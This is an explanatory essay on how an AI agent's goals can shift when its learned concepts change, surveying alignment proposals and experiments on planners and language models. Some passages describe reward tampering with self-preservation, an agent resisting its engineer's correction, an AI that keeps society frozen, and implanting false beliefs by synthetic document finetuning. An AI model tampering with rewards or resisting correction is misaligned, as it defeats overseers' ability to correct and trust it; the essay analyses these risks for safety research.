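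The evidence about moral concepts in language models is mixed. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, compared 23 models with human judgements about everyday actions. They sorted the actions into five pairs of opposite categories, such as care and harm, and averaged each model's representations of the most typical actions in each category. If a model treats two categories as opposites, their averages should point in opposite directions. All 23 models passed this test for sanctity and degradation, but 18 failed for care and harm, and 21 failed for authority and subversion.

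Li and colleagues also tested whether the models tracked how typical an action is of a concept such as harm, since people regard killing as a clearer case of harm than slapping. Even at each model's best layer, the correlation with human judgements averaged 0.37 and never exceeded 0.55.

These results don't prove that the models lack the concepts. Care and harm often involve the same people and situations, so a model might represent them as similar in topic and still tell them apart. Each human judgement came from a single person, so noise could also have lowered the correlations. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that models learn moral concepts in a form "isomorphic to human judgment". It measures how far a model's activations point along moral directions derived from short stories, which may be an easier test than ranking cases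 by typicality.

Even if the agreement were stronger, these models might share our moral concepts because they all learned from text that people wrote. If so, a system that went on to learn mainly from its own experience might not keep those concepts.

Small errors also matter more in a goal than in a description. An agent that maximises a score searches for the situations that score highest, including ones nobody has seen before. Suppose a translation of "living fish" is right about every ordinary harbour but also counts fish frozen in ice as living. The agent might then freeze the whole harbour, because frozen fish are easy to keep and can't swim away.

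### Does translation restore the separation?

Translation automatically makes the matching change in u that an engineer would otherwise make by hand. If the new ontology refines the old one exactly, the agent can learn any amount without changing its effective goal. Translation then gives the engineer most of what she wanted from keeping the goal separate from the agent's knowledge.

But the translated goal function still depends on what the agent knows. De Blanc's procedure calculates τ from both models, including their predictions about actions and observations. If the agent revises its new model, it has to calculate τ again, and its goal function may change. The agent also can't throw away its old ontology, because u has no meaning without it. If it discarded the old ontology after each crisis and translated only from its latest model, small distortions could accumulate.

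An engineer could store the old goal, the old ontology and the rule for choosing a translation on one chip, and let the agent learn on a second. The first chip would never change, but it would contain a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as the goal. Where the translation is inexact, what the agent pursues would still depend on what it had learned. The corridor agent's builders could write the whole first chip before they switched the agent on, but they couldn't tell from that chip alone how the agent would score a cell they didn't know existed.

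## Can an AI be designed so that its goal survives changes in its concepts?

The corridor agent's builders couldn't predict how its goal would translate to a corridor they had never heard of. They might prefer an agent whose goal needs no translation, or one whose goal they can correct whenever its concepts change. Researchers have proposed several designs that could help, but each involves a trade-off.

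### Rewarding a signal

The simplest approach is to leave learned concepts out of the goal. Suppose a warden counts the living fish in the harbour every evening and types the number into a console, and the agent's goal is to maximize the sum of these numbers. An entry of 12 adds 12 to the total whether the agent classes dolphins as fish or as mammals.

The agent also benefits from the warden's knowledge. If she learns that dolphins are mammals, she will stop counting them, and the agent will earn less for saving them without any change to its goal. What the agent earns still depends on a concept of fish, but now on the warden's concept rather than its own.

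The drawback is that the agent, like the one with the delusion box, may get the most reward by typing in the numbers itself. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call this *reward tampering*. They cite earlier work showing that tampering combined with self-preservation is the best way to maximise reward, if the agent can manage it. Self-preservation matters because the agent has to stay switched on, and keep other people away from the console, for the rewards to continue.

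Better knowledge makes the problem worse. While the agent understands only gates and water, the only way it knows to raise the number is to save fish. Once it also understands consoles and wardens, it knows other ways to raise the number, and it may stop saving fish even though its goal hasn't changed.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies future AI that might learn the way the brain does, sees one consolation in an agent that maximises its reward (*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, 2025). People can read the reward function and work out many of the strategies that would score well, although they will miss any that depend on technology nobody has invented. This is harder for an agent whose goal depends on concepts it hasn't learned yet.

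### Freezing the concepts

If the port authority wants the agent's goal to be about fish and not numbers, an engineer could freeze the agent's concept of a fish and let the rest of its world model keep learning. She would copy the part of the network that recognises fish, stop training from changing the copy, and connect the fish counter to it.

How much of the network she copies matters, because the network recognises fish in stages, each working on the output of the one before. Suppose she freezes only the last stage, which reads two numbers from the stage below. The first is high when there are fins and the second when there is rust, and the frozen stage reports a fish when the first is high. If further training swaps the two numbers, the frozen stage will report a fish when the network is shown a rusty gate. Byrnes has a similar worry about brain-like AI. If the part that judges plans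 is frozen while the world model changes, that part could end up responding to something unrelated to the original goal.

So she has to freeze every stage from the camera to the counter. Learning then can't change how the agent scores footage of the harbour. But the agent also has to score plans, and it uses its new concepts to predict their outcomes. It must either convert each prediction into something the frozen stages can process, such as imagined footage, or translate it into the old concepts, as de Blanc's procedure does. Errors in this step can change which plans the agent prefers.

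The other problem is a growing gap between what the goal counts and what the agent knows. Suppose anglers start using rubber lures that wriggle like fish, and the frozen concept counts each lure as a living fish. The rest of the agent learns what rubber is and where to buy lures. If it can either rescue 10 tuna or release 50 lures, it scores the tuna plan 10 and the lure plan 50. It knows the lures aren't alive, but the fish counter doesn't use that knowledge. When the engineer froze the concept, its only known mistake was to include dolphins. As the harbour changes and the agent learns more, it will find more plans that score well only because the concept is out of date.

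Stuart Armstrong uses the term *concept extrapolation* for extending a concept sensibly to new situations. AXRP gives the example of a system that can tell whether a picture contains a hot dog and is then shown a new combination of sausage and bread. An agent with a frozen concept will still give an answer, but the answer can't reflect anything the agent has learned since the concept was frozen. Byrnes imagines an AI that has a fixed concept of human flourishing and prevents people and society from ever changing, because changed people would fit the concept less well.

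The engineer could at least monitor the difference between the frozen count and a count that uses the agent's current concepts. For the lures, the frozen count would be 50 and the current one 0. Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that a monitor could detect when an AI's concepts are breaking down, and one option he considers is having the AI reject any plan that triggers the monitor. But an AI this cautious might never do anything. Its programmers would then make it less cautious until it was useful, and by then it might no longer be safe.

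People may already have partly frozen motives. Byrnes suggests that the brain learns compassion from encounters with people who are physically present, and stops updating it when they are absent. We therefore don't unlearn compassion every time we could get away with cheating an absent friend. But the same kind of mechanism can preserve mistakes, such as a fear of spiders, which may persist after thousands of encounters with harmless ones.

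### A separate cost module

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a design in 2022 that resembles Hibbard's agent, with a goal module that reads a learned world model. A perception module turns sensor data into what LeCun (2023) calls an abstract representation of the state of the world. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the states that would follow. A cost module then scores those states, and the actor looks for the actions with the lowest total cost. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the cost as the agent's level of discomfort. (Some working planners use a simpler cost, the distance from a predicted state to a target state in a learned space.)

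The cost module has two parts. The *intrinsic cost* measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent. Designers build it in, and training can't change it. The *critic* is trainable and learns to predict future intrinsic costs. LeCun (2022) writes both as functions of the state s, so their input is the agent's representation of the world.

This design protects the goal function from training. The agent can't learn to enjoy damage, and an engineer can replace the intrinsic cost without changing the world model. But the state s comes from perception, and *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* explains that every module except the actor and the intrinsic cost is a neural network trained on data. In the harbour agent's notation, LeCun's design fixes u but lets φ change, so further training can still change the effective goal.

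Designers could avoid this by connecting the intrinsic cost to a fixed sensor, such as a battery gauge, but the goal could cover only what such sensors measure. If designers want the agent to be kind, the intrinsic cost has to recognise kindness in s, and they have to write that cost before anyone knows how s will represent kindness. Byrnes argues that LeCun's design might lead to kind and controllable AI, but only if someone solves a hard technical problem centred on the intrinsic cost.

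Changes in perception also affect the critic. The AI researcher Jacob Cannell points out that any efficient planner stores estimates like the critic's, and that updates to its world model start to invalidate them. He says human brains have the same problem and cope with it. LeCun's critic can recover by learning to predict the intrinsic cost again from the new states. But the intrinsic cost has nothing similar to learn from, so if it now scores s incorrectly, the critic will learn to predict those incorrect scores.

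### A world model without a goal

Bengio and colleagues propose an AI designed without a goal. Their *Scientist AI* would have a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It could serve as a guardrail for another AI by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause various harms. The system would block the action if the risk was above a limit set by people.

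The Scientist AI has no goal that a change of concepts could distort, but its answers still depend on its concepts. If the harbour master asks how likely a plan is to kill a fish, and the plan endangers only dolphins, the answer depends on whether the system counts dolphins as fish. Using a formal definition of harm instead won't solve this. Bengio and colleagues write that it seems impossible to formally define the difference between right and wrong behaviour without listing every case.

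The design does have an advantage here, because the system can give probabilities to interpretations as well as events. Suppose it thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the harbour master would count a dolphin as a fish. A plan is certain to kill a dolphin and has a 1 percent chance of killing a true fish. The probability that it kills something she would call a fish is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.307

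or about 31 percent. If the limit is 5 percent, the system blocks the plan. A system that was certain she meant only true fish would have put the risk at 1 percent and allowed it. But a guardrail that considers many interpretations will also block some harmless plans, because they would be harmful under an interpretation nobody intended.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that more computing power will make the answers more accurate, because the training objective has a single best solution. This should reduce chance differences in the concepts learned during training. New data could still change the concepts, and some questions about what people mean may have no settled answer.

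Bengio and his colleagues warn that someone could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal, carrying out its answer and telling it what happened. The agent's goal would be a sentence separate from its knowledge, but what it pursued would still depend on how its world model interpreted that sentence.

### Choosing from concepts the agent already has

Hibbard's designers had to describe a person before the agent had learned any concepts. Designers could instead let the agent learn first, then find the concept they want and make it the goal. Seth Herd, who works with Byrnes, calls this "goals selected from learned knowledge". He compares it to teaching an alien what kindness is. We could show the alien many examples, but it might conclude that we meant something more like charity. If we could read its mind, we could wait until it was thinking about kindness and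 tell it that's what we meant.

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes a version called "retarget the search":

1. Find the AI's internal concept for the intended target, such as what the user wants.
2. Find the internal search process that the AI uses to make plans.
3. Rewire the search so that it aims at the concept.

Retargeting the AI's search assumes that the AI has a suitable concept, as the natural abstraction hypothesis suggests, and a general search process that can take different targets. Wentworth expects engineers to repeat the retargeting regularly during training. He also says the AI should be good at handling changes in its concepts, because otherwise the target may lose its meaning.

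Another safety researcher, Rohin Shah, doubts that AI systems will have such a search process. He argues that an efficient search relies on shortcuts suited to its goal, so engineers who changed the goal would have to replace the shortcuts too. Another commenter gives the example of a chess program that has learned which positions lead to a win. This knowledge would be of little use if the program's goal were changed to having as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replies that an AI can generate many shortcuts for whatever goal it has. In a maze, for example, it can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to guide its search towards any exit. If Shah is right, engineers would have to do a lot of work each time they pointed the goal at a new concept.

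Byrnes's plan is for an AI with a world model and a separate critic that gives a value to each thought. Engineers would find the neurons that become active when someone in a video says "human flourishing". They would check that these neurons represent flourishing and not just the words, and then give the concept a very high value. Herd's *we have promising alignment plans with low taxes* describes this as evoking the representation and setting the weights from it to the critic. The engineers would also limit later updates to the AI's desires, so that no other desire could become as strong.

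Under this design, the AI judges every plan by its current values, which gives it a reason not to deceive itself. Byrnes compares it to someone who loves the moon and could make himself believe that a paper disc on the ceiling is the moon. That person wouldn't do it, because it would do nothing for the moon he cares about now. The agent that values numbers from a console lacks this protection.

The AI could also protect a mistake in this way. Suppose the harbour agent learns that an engineer is about to take dolphins out of its fish category. It currently counts 12 fish under plan B and 10 under plan A, and it predicts that it would choose plan A after the correction. The correction would therefore lead to two fewer fish by its current count, which gives it a reason to stop her. Byrnes expects AI systems with goals about the future to resist changes to their desires by default, though he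 doesn't think this is inevitable, because people often welcome such changes in themselves.

### When the chosen concept changes

Ordinary learning can change a concept without anyone planning it. Herd accepts that a representation's meaning in practice changes if any part of the network keeps learning. He considers this unavoidable in any alignment scheme that uses deep networks, so he expects developers to keep the ability to correct their systems. He favours giving an AI the goal of doing what its users mean and checking with them.

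Byrnes thinks an AI that does original research will have to discover new concepts and use them in its goals, so a concept marked as a goal may turn into something else. He compares this to building the AI's motives on "shifting sand". He says the AI might, for example, replace an old concept with new ones that start with no value. Suppose the harbour agent gives "fish" a value of 10 and everything else 0. It then replaces "fish" with two new concepts, "gill-breathers" and "air-breathers", because they help it predict animals better. If both start at 0, the agent will no longer value any of the animals. As with any split, the old value of 10 doesn't settle whether the goal should now cover both concepts or only the gill-breathers.

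Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because their own concepts seem to extend easily to new cases. When we ask whether some strange future would count as human flourishing, we consult our own sense of whether it would be good. An AI could have the concept without that sense. One commenter replies that models such as Claude Opus can already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral cases. Byrnes answers this kind of objection by saying that such cases aren't truly new to a model trained on an internet full of science fiction. A language model's weights also normally stay fixed while it answers, so its success is weak evidence about an agent that keeps learning.

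A more precise target might help, but it would have to stay precise in any future the AI could bring about, be safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and be useful enough to help protect society from other AI systems. Byrnes knows of no concept that meets all these conditions. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he lists continuous learning and concept extrapolation among his main concerns about the plan. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) raises a related difficulty for the goal of helping people achieve their own goals. People's goals can change, and it is hard to distinguish in a principled way between changing them through advice and changing them through manipulation.

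Cannell is more hopeful. He argues that when a world model improves, designers can use the better concepts to improve a goal that refers to them. They have to make such updates anyway to avoid an ontological crisis. But they need a reliable way to find the right concepts in the new model, and Cannell thinks solving that problem would be most of what alignment requires.

*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) proposes a method that would look for a person's goal instead of a concept such as "fish". The world model learns only to predict observations. A separate program finds the person, called the operator, within the model and works out what she is trying to achieve. It gives each candidate goal U a weight proportional to

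2^(−K(U)) / P(U)

K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of U, and P(U) is the probability that a random policy would achieve U at least as well as the operator does. The program therefore favours simple goals that the operator pursues unusually well. Its estimate of her goal should improve as the world model learns more about her.

Suppose the harbour master is the operator and wants to save only true fish. Describing this goal takes 10 bits, and one random policy in 1,000 does as well at it as she does, so the goal's weight is 1,000/2¹⁰, or about 0.98. Describing "save streamlined swimmers" takes 8 bits, and one random policy in 100 does as well at it as she does, so its weight is 100/2⁸, or about 0.39. The program therefore gives more weight to the correct goal.

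But the description of a goal has to use the world model's own concepts. If the model doesn't distinguish dolphins from fish and needs 14 bits to describe true fish, the weight of the correct goal falls to 1,000/2¹⁴, or about 0.06, and the program favours the wrong goal. More knowledge of the harbour master's work could reverse this. If it showed that only one random policy in 100,000 did as well as she did at saving true fish, the weight would rise to about 6.1. *Finding Goals in the World Model* acknowledges that a preference for simple goals could lead to weird results if the AI's ontology is very different from ours.

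With this method, the agent can revise its concept of a fish without losing track of what the harbour master wants. However, its goal now depends on its concept of the harbour master and on how it recognises someone pursuing a goal. *Finding Goals in the World Model* warns that the method might pick out a chess program or a thermometer instead of the harbour master, since each can look like a very competent agent with a simple goal.

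## What happens when goals and concepts are edited in planning agents?

Unlike the harbour agent, trained agents have no labelled goal chip. Researchers who want to change what an agent pursues have to find something to edit, then work out whether they changed the goal function u, the concept map φ, or only a belief about the current situation. Experiments on small agents in mazes, games and simulated robot tasks include possible examples of each.

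### The maze and the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that moves through mazes to reach a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in a small region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. Using three distances in the maze, the researchers could predict the agent's choice with 82 percent accuracy, compared with 71 percent for always guessing "cheese".

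About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, that roughly correspond to a map of the maze. Eleven of these channels had high values at the position of the cheese. To test what they did, the researchers replaced the activations in all eleven with activations from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at a key fork in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place. So the channels mainly convey where the cheese is, though they have some other influence too.

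The researchers then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to +5.5. The agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. With this edit, the average probability of each correct step towards the chosen square was 0.647. Editing all eleven channels raised it to 0.695, and putting real cheese on the square worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were hard to target by any method.

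Mini and colleagues describe this as steering which goals the network pursues, but an agent that wants cheese and falsely believes the cheese is in the bottom-left corner would also walk there. An engineer could get a similar result from the harbour agent by playing it a fake sonar echo, without changing u or φ.

Another of their experiments supports the second reading. They recorded the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, and it often behaved exactly as if someone had hidden the cheese. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. If subtracting the vector reduced the agent's desire for cheese, the subtraction should have worked wherever the cheese was.

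The researchers also made a "top-right vector", which drew the agent further into the corner. They suggest it raises the priority of going there, which would be a change to u. However, they computed it by comparing a maze with an open path to the extreme corner to one without. The vector may simply have made the agent represent the path as open.

These readings would be easier to tell apart if the network also made predictions. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a model that only predicts. Given an image of a car in a valley and an action, it produces the next image. The car's possible positions lie along a curve in the model's activations. When the researchers moved an activation along the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hills. When they moved it in a straight line, the image became garbled or the car jumped to another place. Because the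 model has no goal, these edits can only have changed what it represented about the car.

If the maze network also predicted images, we could check whether the +5.5 edit made it predict cheese in the new place. If so, the edit changed a belief. If it still predicted cheese in the old place but walked to the new one, the edit changed something more like a goal. φ would not have changed in either case, because the researchers never altered what the network treats as cheese.

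### Transplanting an objective

*Searching for Goals*, a blog post inspired by Wentworth's proposal to retarget an AI's search, describes attempts to redirect a larger agent. The agent is a network with about 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. It earns rewards for achievements that require gathering resources, making tools and fighting monsters.

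The author first looked for the agent's current goal with *linear probes*, which are formulas that predict a property from a weighted sum of activations. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that used only the raw description of the game. A player's surroundings and inventory often make the best next step obvious, so a probe can predict the step without finding any goal inside the agent. Pushing the activations in the directions the probes had found did not make the agent pursue a different goal.

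A second method worked better. The author trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows, and penalised changes to the weights. The author then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01 to 1 percent of the total, was enough for the original agent to earn as much of the new reward as the retrained copy.

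This is some evidence that researchers can redirect an agent without rebuilding most of its network. It counts against a strong form of the neuron-mixing objection, on which any change of goal would disturb everything else. But it doesn't show that the agent has a goal slot. The penalty pushed training toward small changes, and a small change can have large effects even if the changed part of the network doesn't store a goal.

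The author cautions that the transplanted weights may only have strengthened reflexes, such as gathering coal whenever it is nearby. The agent showed no sign of long-term planning that could be redirected to a new goal. Different objectives also seemed to have their own sets of weights, so there may be no single place where an engineer could install any goal.

The experiment provides even less evidence about concept dependence, because it changed the agent's objective and not its concepts. It resembles replacing the harbour agent's fish counter with a seal counter. The Craftax agent also receives the game as symbols rather than pictures, so cows are already labelled as cows. An agent that had to learn from pictures what a cow is could learn the concept incorrectly, and the same transplanted weights might then make it hunt something else.

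### Goals given as pictures

In some recent planners, it is much clearer which part is φ. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, built one that takes a picture of the desired outcome as its goal. It plans as follows:

1. An *encoder*, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, encodes both the current camera image and the goal image.
2. A *predictor*, trained on recordings of actions and their results, estimates the embedding that would follow from each of many possible action sequences.
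3. The planner scores each sequence by the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the goal's embedding. A smaller distance is better.
4. The planner generates new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats the search.

Zhou and colleagues used DINOv2, an encoder already trained on images, and kept it frozen. It gives each small patch of an image its own embedding. The planner in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), V-JEPA 2-AC, works similarly but sums absolute differences instead of squared ones. It carries out only the first action of its plan, then looks again and makes a new plan. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), V-JEPA 2-AC learned to predict the results of actions from less than 62 hours of robot video, and could then control real robot arms without any reward or training for the particular task.

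If g is the goal image, the effective goal of Zhou and colleagues' planner is

U(w) = −‖φ(w) − φ(g)‖²

Here φ is the encoder, and it appears twice. Nobody has to rewrite the goal when the encoder changes, because the new encoder also processes the goal image. If the new encoder only shifts or rotates all the embeddings, or stretches them equally in every direction, the planner prefers the same plans as before.

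The planner's choices can change, however, if the new encoder stretches some directions more than others. Suppose a robot's goal image shows an upright cup on a mark. Plan A would leave the cup upright but 3 centimetres from the mark, while plan B would get it to the mark but knock it over. Two encoders each describe the cup with two numbers. The first is the cup's distance from the mark in centimetres. The second is 0 if the cup is upright, but if it has fallen, encoder 1 gives 1 and encoder 2 gives 5.

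| | Goal image | Plan A | Plan B | Cost of A | Cost of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Encoder 1** | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | 3² = 9 | 1² = 1 | B |
| **Encoder 2** | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 5) | 3² = 9 | 5² = 25 | A |

The goal image and the distance formula are the same in both rows, and both planners correctly predict that plan B will knock over the cup. With encoder 1, a fallen cup on the mark counts as closer to the goal than an upright cup beside the mark. Using absolute differences, as V-JEPA 2-AC does, gives distances of 3 and 1 for plans A and B with encoder 1, and 3 and 5 with encoder 2, so the planners still choose different plans.

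Neither encoder has lost any information about the cup, so an engineer who noticed the problem could fix encoder 1's planner by multiplying the second number by 5 in the distance formula. The same kind of matching change to u restored the harbour agent's old goal after a split.

### What happens when researchers swap encoders?

Real encoders also differ in which things they place close together. *DUET-DINO* (2026) compares DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2 on the same video frames from a robot. It takes a patch of the object the robot is reaching for and finds the patches with the most similar embeddings. DINOv3's matches were mostly on related parts of objects, while V-JEPA 2's were noisier.

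Zhou and colleagues tested their planner with four different encoders. At pushing a block into position, it succeeded 90 percent of the time with DINOv2's patch embeddings, but only 20 to 44 percent of the time with three encoders that summarise the whole image in one embedding. In a simple maze, it succeeded at least 94 percent of the time with all four. The best encoder can also depend on the task. In *LaLa-World* (2026), DINOv2 did better than DINOv3 at pushing a block and gathering loose material, but worse in a maze and on two robot-arm tasks.

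These comparisons don't isolate the encoder's effect on the goal, because each encoder needs its own predictor. A planner may fail because it predicts badly, even if its distances measure success well. An encoder that discards details about position makes both prediction and scoring harder.

In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) first examined LeWorldModel, a planner that trains its encoder and predictor together and scores plans by squared distance between embeddings. For pairs of images, they compared the distance between the embeddings with the real difference in task-relevant facts, such as an object's position. The correlation was only 0.13 for the block-pushing task and zero for Cube, another manipulation task. Yet probes could recover most of these facts accurately from the embeddings.

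They explain this by how much the embeddings vary in each direction. If the variance in one direction is λ, that direction adds 2λ on average to the squared distance between two random embeddings. Suppose half the cups in the invented example have fallen over. Encoder 1's second number then has a variance of 0.25 and adds an average of 0.5 to the squared distance. With encoder 2, it adds 12.5. A probe can detect a fallen cup equally well with either encoder, but the cup's state contributes 25 times as much to the planner's squared distance with encoder 2.

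The researchers then retrained the encoder so that embeddings would be further apart when the task-relevant facts differed more. They kept the same architecture, goal images and distance formula. With one of their two search methods, success rose by 2.5 to 10.2 percentage points across five tasks. They also trained a version that made the relevant facts easier to read from the embeddings without directly adjusting the distances. It did worse than the version with adjusted distances on four of the five tasks.

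The results for Cube suggest that better predictions weren't the main reason for the higher success rate. Adjusting the distances reduced the prediction error by less than 1 percent but raised the success rate from 64.3 to 70.8 percent. The other version reduced the error by 25 percent but reached a success rate of only 68.4 percent. However, the predictor changed along with the encoder, so the experiment doesn't completely separate their effects.

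### When the predictions are perfect

*The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (Hu, 2026; a different Hu) reports the closest experiment to the one we need. It compares several ways of training an encoder, using the same data and the same encoder and predictor designs each time. In one simulated task, a robot has to push a cup to a target, but a hard push will probably tip the cup over permanently. In another, an agent crosses a grid with cliffs.

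Hu's method, Sense, places two situations close together if one often follows the other in the recorded data. An upright cup never follows a fallen one, so the encoder learns to put fallen cups far from upright ones, although nobody has labelled the fallen cups as failures. LeWorldModel's encoder mixes fallen and upright cups together.

When the goal was 40 steps away, Hu also tested the planners with the simulator's perfect predictions instead of the learned predictor's. With LeWorldModel's encoder, the planner still failed in 54 percent of the cup trials and 42 percent of the cliff trials. With Sense, it almost never failed. Since the predictions were correct, the failures must have come from ranking the predicted outcomes badly.

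However, this comparison changes the scoring formula as well as the encoder. Hu used straight-line distance for LeWorldModel but summed absolute differences for Sense. To avoid this problem in a second comparison, Hu trained another encoder in nearly the same way as Sense, but with a distance that is the same in both directions. In Sense's training, the distance from a fallen cup to an upright one can be greater than the distance back. When the planner scores plans with Sense, it adds the distances in both directions, which gives the same sum of absolute differences that it uses with the other encoder.

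With the two-way encoder, the cup fell in 33 percent of the cup trials, and 7 percent of the cliff trials ended in a fall. With Sense, neither happened in any trial. The difference was only 1 percentage point in a box-pushing game, and Sense did slightly worse in a pendulum task, at 22 percent against 20. These figures are probably the best available estimate of how much an encoder can matter when the goal image and scoring formula stay fixed. However, they come from small simulations with three training runs each, and each encoder had its own predictor, which may explain part of the difference.

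It is also debatable whether the encoder changed the planner's goal or only its measure of progress. An outcome that looks exactly like the goal image has a distance of zero under any encoder, so changing the encoder can't make another outcome score better. It can only change how the planner ranks outcomes that fall short. LeWorldModel's planner succeeded in at least 96 percent of trials when the goal was three steps away. It had trouble with more distant goals because it searched only three steps ahead and had to pick the most promising outcome that fell short. For those goals, the distance was partly a forecast, like the value function in the Crafter agent, and a planner can forecast badly without having a different goal.

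But many real goals can't be matched exactly. If a robot has to choose between a fallen cup on the mark and an upright cup beside it, the encoder determines which near miss it chooses. An encoder could also give fallen and upright cups the same embedding, and a fallen cup on the mark would then count as complete success.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

None of these studies keeps a learned goal function fixed while changing the concepts that it reads. An experiment on a simulated harbour could do so:

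1. Train an encoder on images of the harbour, then train a goal function to count living fish from the embeddings. At this stage, the training labels count dolphins as fish.
2. Freeze the goal function and retrain the encoder to separate dolphins from fish.
3. Correct for any simple relabelling of the embeddings.
4. Give both encoders the simulator's images of many complete outcomes, and count how many pairs of outcomes the goal function now ranks the other way round.
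5. Repeat the test with an encoder that has had the same amount of extra training but hasn't learned to separate dolphins from fish.

The third step matters because a retrained encoder may only relabel its concepts, as the Fahrenheit thermometer did, and the frozen goal function would then misread them. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) notes that an encoder's coordinates keep drifting while an agent learns.

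Researchers face a similar problem when they join one agent's encoder to another agent's *controller*, the part that chooses actions. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025) describes a way to translate between the two. In a car-racing game, the combined agents performed about as well as agents trained as a whole. In a spacecraft-landing game, they did much worse, though still better than agents combined without translation. A controller contains skills as well as a goal, so these results don't measure the effect on the goal alone. But the experimenters in the harbour could use the same idea, fitting the translation on images without dolphins so that it wouldn't undo the change they wanted to study.

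The fourth step, the outcome-ranking test, uses images of what actually happened, so the predictor can't affect the result. The experiment would measure how often a change in φ reverses a trained agent's ranking, and how many of the reversals come from the new concept rather than from drift. If the new concept causes the reversals, they should mostly involve pairs that trade dolphins against fish and be much rarer in the fifth step.

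## What happens when a language model's concepts are edited?

The concept map φ and the goal function u are easy to tell apart in Zhou and colleagues' planner, but nobody can identify the part of a language model that scores outcomes. Language models do have concepts that a block-pushing robot lacks, such as honesty, cruelty and cheating. Researchers can change what a model has learned about these concepts and see whether it then pursues different goals.

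### Changing a fact

The most direct method, *knowledge editing*, alters the weights that produce a particular answer. For example, an engineer might edit a model so that it gives a company's headquarters as Lisbon instead of Oslo. The model should then also change its answer about which country the company is based in. Cohen and colleagues named these further changes *ripple effects* in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), and found that the leading methods of the time often failed to produce them. Edits can also change knowledge that should stay the same. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes these unwanted changes mainly to correlations between the model's internal representations.

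Suppose a language model ran the harbour, and an engineer edited it to say that dolphins aren't fish. If the edit didn't carry over to the model's related reasoning, the model might pass a quiz about dolphins and still count them as fish in its rescue plans. Its effective goal would be the same as before, although anyone judging by the quiz would think it had changed.

A newer method, *synthetic document finetuning*, tries to change a belief more thoroughly. Researchers have a language model write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a claim as true, then train the target model on them as if they were ordinary text. Slocum, Minder and colleagues compared this method with weight edits and persuasive prompts in *Believe It or Not* (2025). They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as a golfer's decision to reject a contract,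 and others were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They first tested whether the models used the false facts. For the cake temperature, they asked the models for a smart oven's code, safety rules for a commercial bakery and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. The models trained on the documents and the prompted models usually relied on the false temperature, but the models with edited weights mostly didn't.

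The researchers then told each model that it had just been trained on something false, and had a second model argue against the false fact for four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the false fact, while the document-trained models kept believing all but the most absurd ones. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to combine the two approaches by training a model to treat facts in a marked part of its prompt like facts learned from documents. The resulting beliefs are stronger than those from ordinary prompting but less robust than those from document training.

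Slocum and colleagues also looked inside a smaller model, in which they had implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones. They trained linear probes to tell true statements from false ones, including the implanted ones. The probes identified most of the false facts, but they classified some plausible ones as true. These were all the false claims about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events.

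However, a model can deeply hold a false belief without its goal changing. A model that believes the higher temperature is correct will set the oven too hot, but it would presumably still rank a good cake above a burnt one. Slocum and colleagues note that they tested isolated facts, not beliefs about values.

### Swapping a concept in mid-thought

Researchers can also change a concept while the model is using it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the *Jacobian lens*, a tool the researchers tested mainly on Anthropic's Claude models. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely, on average, to say that word now or later. If the direction for "spider" is strongly active, the model is probably using the concept of a spider, even if the word never appears in its answer.

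To swap "spider" for "ant", the researchers measure how strongly each direction is present in an activation h, exchange the two strengths and write the result back:

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here V contains the two directions, c contains their strengths, and σ swaps them. If "spider" has a strength of 5 and "ant" a strength of 1, the edit subtracts 4 units of "spider" and adds 4 units of "ant". Any part of the activation at right angles to both directions stays the same.

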